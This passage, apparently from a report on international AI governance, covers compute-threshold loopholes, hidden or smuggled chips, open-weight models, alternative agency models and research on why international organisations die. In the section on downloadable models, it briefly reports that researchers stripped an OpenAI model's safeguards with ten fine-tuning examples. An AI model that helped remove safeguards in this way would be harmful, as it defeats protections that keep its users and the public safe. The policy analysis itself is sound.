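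Ansari reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, and that some experts want to raise the European Union's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A higher threshold would keep regulators focused on the leading models, but it would also exempt more models that are as capable as earlier leaders, including any whose capabilities had worried governments.

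Published proposals differ widely on where a ban should start. Koopmanschap and Barten found four that limit total training compute, with thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agency could keep a given capability out of reach forever. They think it should concentrate on the newest models, so that governments learn what these can do and can prepare defences before many others have them. That would be more useful for dangers that have a defence, such as software flaws that companies can fix, than for dangers that have none.

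### Hidden and scattered chips

The 29,000 chips in the example would need roughly 30 megawatts of power, and satellites would probably find the data centre housing them. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A site that size has large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd next to a fairly small building. In a test, one computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below.

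The 3,200 chips would need only about 3 megawatts of power. A data centre with around 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These estimates also assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the chips. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

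American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about seven months (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). At $30,000 each, that would be around 5,000 chips, more than the second run in the example needs.

A developer could also spread one training run across several small sites. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data, but newer methods reduce the amount. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. The leading models are much larger, so these results do not yet show that a company could train one the same way.

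Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. Developers could still use them to answer users' questions in text, but would find it hard to use them in a larger training run. Limits like this would become less effective as developers learned to train models with less communication between chips. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, which would make the agency bigger and more intrusive.

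### Capability that a training limit misses

A model can keep improving after its main training run. Ansari lists four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos found in compute thresholds:

- A developer can give an existing model more training, with each round below the limit.
- It can use a large model to teach a smaller one.
- It can enlarge a model after the first run.
- It can let a finished model do more computing on each question, which often produces better answers.

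An agency could close some of these loopholes by adding up all the training that contributed to a model. Inspectors would then need the full history of the model and of any other model used to train it. Extra computing while a model runs is harder to limit, because the same chips may be serving millions of harmless users. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model to monitor how people use it. They suggest keeping the weights in a closely guarded data centre and monitoring that facility.

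Theft would defeat this plan, because a thief could run the copied model on far fewer chips than its developer used to create it. The agency might find that the developer had followed every rule while someone in another country was using the same model without any controls.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and people can run many of them on ordinary computers. Inspectors then have no data centre to visit, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

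Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of an OpenAI model by training it on just ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did this through OpenAI's own service, so releasing fewer models for download would not solve the whole problem. But OpenAI can close a customer's account or withdraw the service, while a developer has no such control over a downloaded copy. This kind of retraining also uses too little compute to reach any practical threshold.

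An agency would have to act on open-weight models before their developers publish them. It could require tests and ask governments to delay the release of any model that failed. It would have to decide correctly the first time, even though nobody has a reliable test for every dangerous ability.

Gomes opposes simply restricting open models, which give countries without large data centres a way to use and adapt advanced AI. Gomes thinks bans would push people towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services, and would rather build controls into the chips that run the models. These controls could help with new chips in data centres, but would do little about older chips or the laptops that can already run smaller models.

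### Military secrets

Armed forces will not want foreign inspectors to see what their AI systems do. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for weapons and other mobile devices that use AI. An agency could exempt these devices and still monitor the large data centres where developers train the most capable models.

Governments might object to that too, because a monitoring device could contain hidden spying equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine the designs, take apart a random sample of the devices, and limit how much data the rest can send out. The United States and the Soviet Union set some precedent for sharing sensitive information with a rival when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

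An exemption for military data centres would be simpler to negotiate, but it would give governments an obvious place to do forbidden training. Inspectors might still be allowed to count the chips and measure the power supply. They would then know how much computing the site could do, but could not verify what the computing was used for. A military site with 50,000 of the chips in the example could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months.

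## Would another agency be a better model?

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have to send inspectors into data centres. Other international bodies get results without visiting companies. Those in aviation and finance assess governments, one in climate science reviews research, and one in particle physics runs a shared laboratory.

### Aviation: auditing the regulator

ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, has 193 member states. Its minimum safety standards let them rely on each other's paperwork. China, for example, accepts a foreign pilot's licence only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's.

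By the late 1990s, concern was widespread that some countries were supervising aviation badly. ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution* describes how the organisation responded in January 1999 with regular, mandatory audits. By January 2025 it had audited 187 states, which according to ICAO oversee 99% of international air traffic.

ICAO's auditors examine a government's laws and resources, but do not audit airlines or airports. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that a "significant safety concern" therefore means the state is not supervising safety well enough, and need not mean that any airline is unsafe. ICAO publishes the safety results and flags serious concerns that a state does not quickly fix. It shares security results only with governments because they could help someone plan an attack. An AI organisation would have the same reason to keep quiet about weak security at a company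 with valuable models.

ICAO's members can keep a country's airlines out of their airports, a power ICAO itself lacks. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other countries meet ICAO standards. If a country does not, the FAA can stop its airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies, so airlines may lose access to the world's largest markets if their government neglects safety. ICAO also arranges help. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four countries went there to train staff.

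Powerful countries accept audits too. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reported that ICAO had audited the FAA and raised no significant safety concerns, at a time when American lawmakers were criticising its oversight of Boeing.

Trager and colleagues note that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. ICAO deserves only some of the credit, because aircraft improved enormously over those 75 years and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes.

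### Finance: a public list of weak countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) operates with even less formal power. The G7 created it without a treaty in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its mandate later expanded to cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It checks whether a country has the right laws and whether the authorities apply them effectively.

The FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. A country on the grey list has promised to fix its problems by agreed dates, and the FATF monitors its progress (FATF's *grey list*, 2026). In June 2026 the FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to this list and removed Algeria and Namibia (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2026). The black list, which is for the worst cases, covered Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in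 October 2025 (NGM's *Updating jurisdiction classifications*, relaying a notice from Australia's financial intelligence agency).

Banks do much of the enforcement. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) observe that private financial institutions tend to reduce their dealings with blacklisted countries. They suggest that a similar list for AI could discourage companies from investing where the rules are weak.

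The lists seem to change laws. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They also warn that money laundering is hard to measure, so it is harder to tell whether the new laws reduced it.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues want to apply this approach to civilian AI through an International AI Organization. They call it "jurisdictional certification" because the organisation would certify a country's system of regulation, not its companies or their models. It would work as follows:

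1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards and set up national AI regulators.
2. The organisation writes detailed standards with help from regulators and companies. One version would require licences for training models with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and is able to enforce them. It certifies the countries that pass.
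4. Certified countries refuse to import products if anyone used AI from an uncertified country to make them. They can also stop exporting advanced chips to uncertified countries.
5. In a stricter version, a country has to write these trade bans into its own law before the organisation will certify it.

Imposing sanctions costs a country money, so each government would prefer to leave it to the others. The fifth step is meant to solve this common problem by putting the bans in every member's law beforehand. They would then take effect without a new decision, and governments that wanted to avoid them would have to change the rules together.

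Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, a small country that could not afford an expert regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, while its own courts and officials remained responsible for penalties. They also argue that the trade bans could be legal under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which allow exceptions for safety and national security as long as governments do not use the exceptions to disguise protectionism.

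Under the scheme, national regulators would deal with leading AI companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to enter them. This should make it easier for the United States and China to accept than an IAEA-style agency. But to write good standards, the organisation would need some knowledge of the newest methods, which companies would not want rivals to learn. For example, it could not keep a compute threshold up to date without knowing how efficient training had become.

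Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's methods for handling intelligence, such as briefing only the Director General and a few staff. A government could also recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, but other governments might then suspect it of trying to hold back their companies.

### Where the trade penalty could fail

Border officials can see a foreign airliner, but they often cannot see AI. If a carmaker in a certified country used a model from an uncertified country to design its brakes, nothing about the finished car would reveal this, and officials would have to rely on the carmaker's records. Responsibly harvested wood also looks like any other wood, so the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies it, audits every company that handles it on its way to the customer. But an engineer can consult an AI model in seconds, and auditors could hardly check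 every such use. The ban would work better for AI services that companies sell openly under their own names.

How well the penalty works also depends on which country breaks the rules. None of the three countries on the FATF's black list is a major financial centre, so banks can avoid them at little cost. AI is much more concentrated. Trager and colleagues reproduce figures that put private investment in AI in 2022 at $47.4 billion in the United States, $13.4 billion in China and $4.4 billion in the United Kingdom, which came third. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, other members would have to give up most of the leading AI products or ignore their own rules.

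Trager and colleagues accept that the stricter version could collapse if a few key markets left, since other countries might then drop their bans too. They also think the great powers have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. All of them want safe flights and fewer nuclear-armed states, but some might use an AI organisation to learn about their rivals' technology. One option is to start with a group of like-minded countries and expand later. Klein and Patrick warn that rival groups could copy this approach. A Chinese-led group with its own certificates would give countries that failed the first group's test somewhere else to trade.

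Certification might still do a lot of good among countries that want access to American, European or Chinese markets. It would do less about military AI, which Trager and colleagues leave to separate agreements.

### Climate science: agreeing on the facts

The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel since 1988, has no power over companies or governments. Its 195 member states elect a group of senior scientists, who choose experts to review the published research. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but they do not edit the full report this way.

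This approval makes it harder for a government to dismiss the findings later, but it also lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 they took out figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the full report.

An AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) could appeal to governments that disagree about regulation, since it would not tell them what to do. The countries at Britain's AI summit in 2023 commissioned a scientific report inspired by the IPCC and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI.

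The main difficulty is speed. A full IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. If scientists had begun one on AI when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they would finish around 2029. Klein and Patrick propose dividing the work among smaller panels, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does, and issuing warnings between reports. They also want a public register of new developments in civilian AI.

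An AI panel would need companies' researchers and access to their newest models, but governments might use the panel's conclusions to regulate those companies. Klein and Patrick think governments may therefore want to keep final control. That control would not force a company to show the panel an unreleased model.

### Physics: sharing a laboratory

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share machines that few could afford to build alone, such as the Large Hadron Collider. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) credits the call for a "CERN for AI" to Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist. He wanted an international project with enough money for ambitious basic research and a commitment to share the results.

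People now use the phrase for several different projects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a general computing centre for researchers, a laboratory that trains the most advanced models, one that works on public goods such as medicine and clean energy, and one that studies how to control AI. The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues is an example of the last.

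A laboratory training advanced AI would compete with private firms for chips and staff, a problem CERN doesn't have because no company builds giant colliders for profit. In 2022 alone, private investors put several times the cost of the Large Hadron Collider into American AI companies. Klein and Patrick recommend finding out what research is missing before governments pay for a laboratory this expensive.

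Safety research is a better fit because companies may neglect work that brings them no profit. But publishing it can be risky. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gives the example of a method that achieves the same ability with a smaller, more understandable model. If another developer applied that method to the largest models, it could make them much more capable.

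A CERN for AI would also leave everyone else free to build what they liked. It could produce better safety methods, but companies would not have to use them.

### One laboratory with exclusive rights

Hausenloy and colleagues propose removing that freedom by creating a single multinational laboratory, MAGIC, and banning advanced AI development everywhere else. The "AGI" in MAGIC stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. *Taking control* (2023) makes the same proposal and argues that the laboratory could work carefully because it would have no competitors.

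Member states would order cloud computing companies to block any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, though smaller runs could continue. They would also check that other members did the same, track advanced chips, and refuse to sell those chips to countries outside the agreement.

Inside the laboratory, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more powerful systems, and if not, they would stop until someone made a breakthrough. The computers would have no internet connection. Staff would face background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a location because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

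Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. This could attract countries that could not build advanced AI themselves. But the more countries send researchers, the harder it becomes to keep secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban but far fewer take part in the most sensitive research, so most members would have to trust results they could not check.

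They cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that a large project can stay secret. It is a poor example because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union while the project was under way.

The comparison with CERN is also weak. CERN holds its position because its machines are so expensive, and any country with enough money is free to build a larger collider. MAGIC would need a ban on advanced AI development elsewhere, and enforcing it would take chip tracking and inspections much like those of an IAEA for AI. That makes MAGIC closer to the failed Baruch Plan. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would agree to the ban or what laws would enforce it.

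Putting all advanced research in one place would end the race between companies, but it would also give its managers enormous power. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure and control.

### One agency or several?

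Governments could also combine these models, with one body reviewing the science, another setting standards and a third inspecting data centres. Klein and Patrick expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the rest. They argue that AI raises too many different problems for one organisation, and that separate bodies can have different members. A scientific panel could include every country, for example, while a smaller group agreed on stricter rules.

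Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked at how centralised and decentralised governance had worked in other fields and found good reasons to want a central body. It can stop agreements from working against each other. The Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged industry to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree to phase them down. A single body also saves money, which matters most to poor countries and campaign groups that cannot send people to every meeting.

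Central bodies are often slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs, while the trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be particularly hard because a few countries have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know more than governments. But large negotiations can be quick when governments want the same thing. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month in 1944.

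Companies can influence the rules more easily if they need to lobby only one organisation. Having several organisations does not necessarily prevent this kind of capture, because a rich company or government can send people to all of them and a small country cannot. The Forest Stewardship Council gives environmental, social and economic interests equal voting power, which makes it harder for industry to take over. An AI body could do something similar whether or not it was the only one.

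**Choosing the weakest forum.** A government can take an issue to whichever of several available bodies suits it. After the United States blocked France and Canada's planned AI panel at the G7 in 2019, the talks moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Klein and Patrick say the resulting Global Partnership on AI has not gained the authority its founders hoped for, and that its membership rules make it hard to expand.

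A good proposal can also succeed by moving to another forum. Campaigners against landmines gave up on slow UN weapons talks, and willing governments agreed on a ban elsewhere in 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, so the ban did not bind them. An AI treaty without those countries would not cover most of the companies it was meant to control.

If governments put all their AI governance into one organisation and it fails, they lose all of it at once. Cihon and colleagues fear that a public failure could also discredit later, better proposals. An organisation that survives without achieving much may be worse, because governments can point to it as a reason not to create another. Cihon and colleagues suggest regular renegotiation or an expiry date, so that members have to decide whether the body is still useful. That would help an AI agency keep up with the technology, but it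 would also give an unhappy great power a convenient moment to leave.

Cihon and colleagues recommended in 2020 that governments watch how existing bodies developed before deciding whether to centralise. They thought a badly designed central body could be worse than several separate ones. Klein and Patrick are more confident that several bodies will emerge, but they warn that great-power disputes can badly divide such a system, as they already have in cyberspace.

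The best arrangement probably depends on the job. Two scientific panels can catch each other's mistakes, though their disagreements may be a nuisance. But a register that tracks chips has to be complete. If two rival agencies each kept half of it, neither could tell whether a missing chip was in a secret data centre or on the other agency's list.

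## How often do international organisations die, and of what?

Whichever model governments chose for an AI agency, it would have to survive elections, rivalries and disputes over money. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them (39%) had ended by 2015. Many scholars of international relations used to assume that such bodies hardly ever die, because they are hard to create and their staff defend them.

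That share covers two centuries and two world wars. The number of early failures is more useful to someone planning a new agency. Only 47 of the 561 organisations, about one in twelve, ended within ten years of their founding. Roughly one in five ended within twenty years, though this slightly understates the risk because the youngest organisations had not reached that age by 2015. Wasil argued that an AI agreement could give safety researchers useful time if it held for 10 or 30 years, and most international organisations have lasted at least ten.

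### What counts as a death?

An organisation can end in five ways, and in two of them its work normally continues somewhere else.

| How it ends | Number by 2015 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession: a new body takes over its work | 61 | The League of Nations, followed by the United Nations |
| Dissolution: members agree to close it | 58 | The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, in 1991 |
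| Disuse: it shows no activity for ten years | 48 | The Conference of Independent African States |
| Merger or absorption | 40 | Two European space bodies that became the European Space Agency in 1975 |
| Expiry: its treaty runs out | 4 | The European Coal and Steel Community, in 2002 |

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni could not classify a few others. Excluding successions and mergers, about 110 organisations, or one in five of all those founded, ended without formally handing over their work.

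It is not always clear whether an organisation has died. The International Bureau of Education counts as dead in the statistics because UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, absorbed it in 1969, but it kept much of its independence.

### Measuring the risk

The 218 dead organisations lasted 23 years on average. This average leaves out organisations that still exist, including a commission for the Rhine that dates from 1815, so it is not the life expectancy of an international organisation. Researchers account for this with survival analysis, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients live.

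For each year, they count the organisations that exist and work out what share of them end. This share is the hazard. A hazard ratio compares two groups:

*hazard ratio = yearly risk in one group ÷ yearly risk in the other*

Suppose, using invented figures, that 4% of security organisations and 2% of technical ones end each year. The hazard ratio is 2, meaning a security body is twice as likely to end in any given year. After twenty years, 56% of the security bodies and 33% of the technical ones would be gone. The first share is only about 1.7 times the second because an organisation can die only once, so fewer security bodies are left to end in later years.

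Many of the results below come from a version called the Cox model, which estimates the effect of one feature, such as age or size, while holding the others constant. Its results usually appear as coefficients, which are easy to convert:

*hazard ratio = e^coefficient*

where *e* is about 2.718. A coefficient of zero gives a ratio of 1, meaning no difference in risk. A negative coefficient gives a ratio below 1, meaning a lower risk.

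### Which organisations die?

An organisation's chance of ending depends heavily on its job. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) reports that security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as bodies that set standards. The coefficients in her earlier study (2018) imply a hazard ratio of about 2.2 for all endings, or about 3.8 if successions and mergers count as survival.

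She argues that states still need common standards for post or weights after a political upheaval, so they replace a technical body that no longer works well. But a security body can lose its whole purpose. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, an American-led alliance against communism, closed in the 1970s after relations between the United States and China improved.

Technical organisations also survived the First World War better than others. Of the 19 that existed in 1914, only two had ended by 1929, compared with six of the ten economic organisations and both of the security organisations. During the Great Depression, however, technical organisations died at a slightly higher rate than the others. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suspects that they ran out of money.

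A technical subject can also become political. The International Copyright Organization, founded in 1952, had 14 members on four continents and worked in a fairly calm period, so statistically it should have had a good chance of surviving. But many newly independent countries imported most of their books and wanted cheaper access to them, while book-exporting countries wanted to protect their authors and publishers. The organisation closed in 1971, and a new UN body took over the offices of an older rival. An AI agency could face a similar dispute if poorer countries came to see its safety rules as a way to keep them dependent on foreign companies.

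New organisations are especially likely to end in a crisis. Between 1939 and 1949, 55% of those less than ten years old ended, compared with 27% of all organisations. In the calmer years from 1968 to 1978, the figure for young organisations was 15%. The risk of ending is greatest in an organisation's first three decades and levels off at around fifty years. By then, governments have built offices and routines around the organisation, and leaving it would mean changing them.

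**Size.** Each extra member is associated with about a 3% lower yearly risk of death, according to the coefficient in the 2018 study. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them, so size may partly result from success. Size also gave little protection in the Second World War. Organisations that died between 1939 and 1949 had 20 members on average, and survivors had 23. Between 1968 and 1978, the averages were 8 for those that died and 28 for survivors.

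About 28% of global organisations have ended, compared with 41% of regional ones. These percentages are a safer guide than her statistical model, which puts a European body's risk at seven times that of a global one. That figure is hard to interpret because the model treats an organisation's region and its membership rules as separate features, although nearly all global organisations are open to every state and most others are not.

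The summary of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 2020 article lists a lack of centralised structures among the things that make an organisation likely to die, but the detailed results give this only mixed support. She scored organisations from 0 to 3 on whether they could settle disputes, monitor members and enforce rules. The organisations that died had a higher average score than the survivors from 1939 to 1949 (0.6 against 0.4), but a lower one from 1968 to 1978. She found no significant effect in either period. These results give little reason to think that the power to inspect and punish would, by itself, make an AI agency last longer.

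### Does a large staff keep an organisation alive?

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied a sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. They drew most of the sample at random from a list of 534, then added some prominent bodies such as the UN and NATO. They counted an organisation as dead only if no other body had replaced or absorbed it. By this definition, 36 had died, while 16 had been replaced, 9 had merged into other bodies, and 89 still existed.

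Only one feature in the study, the size of the secretariat, clearly predicted which organisations would survive. The coefficients for having more than 50 staff range from −1.46 to −2.32 across versions of the model, equivalent to hazard ratios of about 0.23 to 0.10. If an organisation with a smaller staff had a 3% chance of dying each year, a similar one with more than 50 staff would have a chance of between 0.3% and 0.7%.

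Debre and Dijkstra chose 50 staff as the dividing line because smaller secretariats mostly arrange meetings, translate documents and give legal advice. Larger ones usually have policy departments, whose staff can suggest compromises, find new tasks or look for money elsewhere. For example, when the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency's staff persuaded other governments to promise more, and it kept working.

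Only four of the large organisations in the sample died: the League of Nations, the commission that oversaw the Rhineland after the First World War, Comecon (the Soviet bloc's economic organisation) and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. The Bureau is less well known than the others but closer to AI in subject. It worked on computing from 1974 to 1988 and had 40 member states and 82 staff. It closed because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO was competing with it.

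Debre and Dijkstra expected organisations to live longer if their treaties had flexible terms, such as withdrawal clauses, amendment procedures and expiry dates, that let them adapt to events. They found no significant effect, though with 36 deaths in the sample they could easily have missed a modest benefit. The result still weakens the hope that regular renegotiation, which Cihon and colleagues suggested for an AI organisation, would keep such a body alive.

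Voting rules are a partial exception. Organisations that could decide by majority vote were at greater risk when young and at lower risk later. In one version of the model, the comparison with organisations that need consensus is

*hazard ratio = e^(4.96 − 1.93 × ln(age))*

where ln is the natural logarithm and age is in years. This gives a ratio of about 6 at five years, 1 at thirteen years and 0.2 at thirty. The exact values are rough, since only 12 of the 60 organisations with majority voting had died. Debre and Dijkstra think that stable voting coalitions may take time to form, after which majorities can prevent deadlock.

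Different features predicted replacement. States were more likely to replace an organisation if its members disagreed widely in their UN votes, and less likely if it had strong institutions such as a system for settling disputes. Members who cannot agree on how to reform a body sometimes find it easier to start a new one.

The result for staff size may be somewhat exaggerated. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had ended. They classed an organisation as small if historical sources described it but gave no sign of a sizeable staff. Some dead organisations may therefore count as small only because they left poor records.

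### When major organisations die

Most of the international organisations that have died were small. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, classed an organisation as major if it had at least half the world's states as members, strong institutions or at least 50 staff. By this definition, 10% of major organisations had died, compared with 33% of minor ones. None of the eleven organisations that met all three conditions had died.

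After checking the records and adding cases the original list had missed, they counted 21 dead major organisations. The table groups these by the main cause they give.

| Main cause | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| States wanted a more ambitious order after the Second World War | 6 | League of Nations |
| The leading country or group declined | 3 | Warsaw Pact |
| The task was largely done or the mandate ran out | 3 | International Refugee Organization |
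| A rival body did similar work | 2 | Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics |
| Its work moved to private companies | 2 | International Telecommunications Satellite Organization |
| Members quarrelled | 1 | Arab Maghreb Union |
| War disrupted its work | 1 | Kagera River organisation, in East Africa |
| Mismanagement | 1 | A Central American industrial research institute |
| No cause given | 2 | Moselle pollution commission |

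The total is approximate. Dijkstra and Debre themselves note that the Moselle commission still has a working secretariat in Germany, and say only that the true number is between one and two dozen.

The International Refugee Organization shows that a large staff does not guarantee an organisation's survival. Set up in 1946 to help people whom the war had displaced in Europe, it had nearly 2,900 international staff by 1949. The United States paid more than half of its budget and wanted to close it. By then there were fewer refugees in western Europe, and the organisation's camps there were of little use to refugees elsewhere. It closed in 1952, and a UN refugee office with a much smaller budget continued part of its work.

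An AI agency could be in the same position if one country paid for most of it. Its inspectors and equipment might also be hard to use for anything else, although governments would probably still need to monitor AI in some form.

### Alive, but doing very little

An organisation can fail without dying. Julia Gray, a political scientist, calls organisations "zombies" if they continue to operate without making progress on the task they were given. Dijkstra and Debre report that in her 2018 study only about half of international economic organisations were working properly, and the rest were dead or zombies. Her results also suggest that secretariats matter, because organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract able staff and let them act independently.

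Zombies are hard to count because some revive. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of five North African states, stopped holding meetings in 1994 because of a dispute over its presidency. Gray says it resumed its activities in 2012, after the Arab Spring. Dijkstra and Debre class it as dead, although its secretariat is still open, because by their account its members have not held a full meeting since 2007.

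An AI agency that kept publishing reports after losing access to the leading companies could be more dangerous than one that shut down, because its reports might give governments false confidence. After a shutdown, governments would at least know that nobody was inspecting. Since an agency can fail in this way without closing, death rates understate how often it might fail at its job.

### Does an organisation die when members leave?

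States announced more than 400 withdrawals from international organisations between 1913 and 2022. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the organisation later died in about one case in six. To test whether the withdrawals contributed to these deaths, they compared organisations that lost members with those that did not, using data up to 2014.

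The departure of one ordinary member made no clear difference to whether an organisation survived. A country usually leaves because its aims differ from those of the other members, and the remaining members may then find it easier to agree. Countries rarely say they are leaving because the organisation doesn't work.

An organisation was more likely to die when a larger share of its members left. The remaining members then have to pay more and get less in return, which gives them a reason to leave too. A few departures close together may also show that the organisation has a problem its members cannot fix.

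Organisations that lost the most powerful state in their region tended to survive. The remaining members often agreed to reforms to bring that state back, and many of these states returned, sometimes after winning only small concessions. But powerful states may be more willing to leave organisations they expect to last, which would make their exits look less dangerous than they are.

This is only partly reassuring for an AI agency. If a powerful state leaves a health organisation, the staff can still vaccinate children in other countries. If the United States left an AI agency, inspectors would lose access to many of the data centres they most needed to see, and China would have little reason to keep its own open to inspection. The departure of one member out of 100 could therefore remove a large share of what the agency was supposed to monitor.

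### Why the studies disagree about outside shocks

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that outside shocks, such as wars and depressions, are a leading cause of death among international organisations, but Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect from the outside pressures they tested. The two studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compared whole periods of history, such as 1939–1949 and 1968–1978. A world war can end an organisation in many ways, such as by stopping travel or cutting off its funds. Debre and Dijkstra looked at each organisation year by year and checked whether its members had fought each other, how power was distributed among them, and whether their incomes had fallen. If an organisation's members stayed at peace but it went bankrupt during a world war, these measures might not reflect the cause.

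The dates also matter, because most of Debre and Dijkstra's models begin in 1945 and so leave out both world wars and the Great Depression. They start then because they use votes in the UN General Assembly to measure disagreement between members. One version goes back to 1815 and still shows no effect, but it covers only the organisations in their sample. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also counts an organisation as dead when a successor replaces it, and governments replaced many organisations after 1945.

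Debre and Dijkstra argue that shocks mainly kill small organisations, which fits most of the evidence. But they also identify exceptions among large ones, linking the League's death to the Second World War, the Rhineland commission's to German rearmament and Comecon's to the end of the Cold War.

None of the studies can prove what causes an organisation to survive. Powerful states give money and staff to the bodies they value and also protect them in a crisis, so a large secretariat may be a sign of support that would have kept the organisation alive anyway. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and claim only to have found a relationship. Researchers cannot test the effect by assigning extra staff to organisations at random. Governments that hired 60 people for an AI agency that the United States and China both disliked would have no reason to expect its risk of death to fall by three-quarters.

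### The risks facing a new AI agency

The studies still give a rough idea of which kinds of agency would be most fragile.

| Feature | Risk of death in the studies | How it might apply to an AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| Security work | Higher | Strongest for an agency that limits what rival powers can build |
| Youth | Higher, especially in a crisis | Unavoidable |
| Few members | Higher | Likely if a small group of states starts it |
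| More than 50 staff | Much lower | Likely if it carries out inspections |
| Majority voting | Higher at first, then lower | Possible with a board like the IAEA's |
| Strong central powers | No clear effect | Likely if it monitors and punishes |
| Flexible treaty terms | No clear effect | A matter for the negotiators |

We cannot multiply these risks to get an overall probability, because they come from different models and some overlap. The data stop in 2014 or soon after, and none of the studies covers what happens when private companies control most of what an organisation has to inspect.

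The proposals described earlier would carry different risks. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would be the most exposed at the start, because it deals directly with the balance of power and both the United States and China would have to keep agreeing. Belfield's agency would be safer from a quarrel between the two because China would be outside it, but it would probably have fewer members and depend heavily on the United States. The certification body that Trager and colleagues propose would be more like a technical organisation, since it would mostly check national regulators and leave military AI alone. Its trade bans could still draw it into the kind of dispute that ended the International Copyright Organization.

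A new agency would be most fragile in its first decade or two, when advanced AI could also be changing the balance of power between countries. That change might produce the kind of shock that has killed young organisations in the past.

The IAEA had some of the same weaknesses when it opened in 1957. It was new, it dealt with materials for nuclear weapons, and its two most powerful members were Cold War enemies. It has still lasted almost seventy years, though neither country had to open its weapons programme to inspectors.

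## What happened when great powers walked out?

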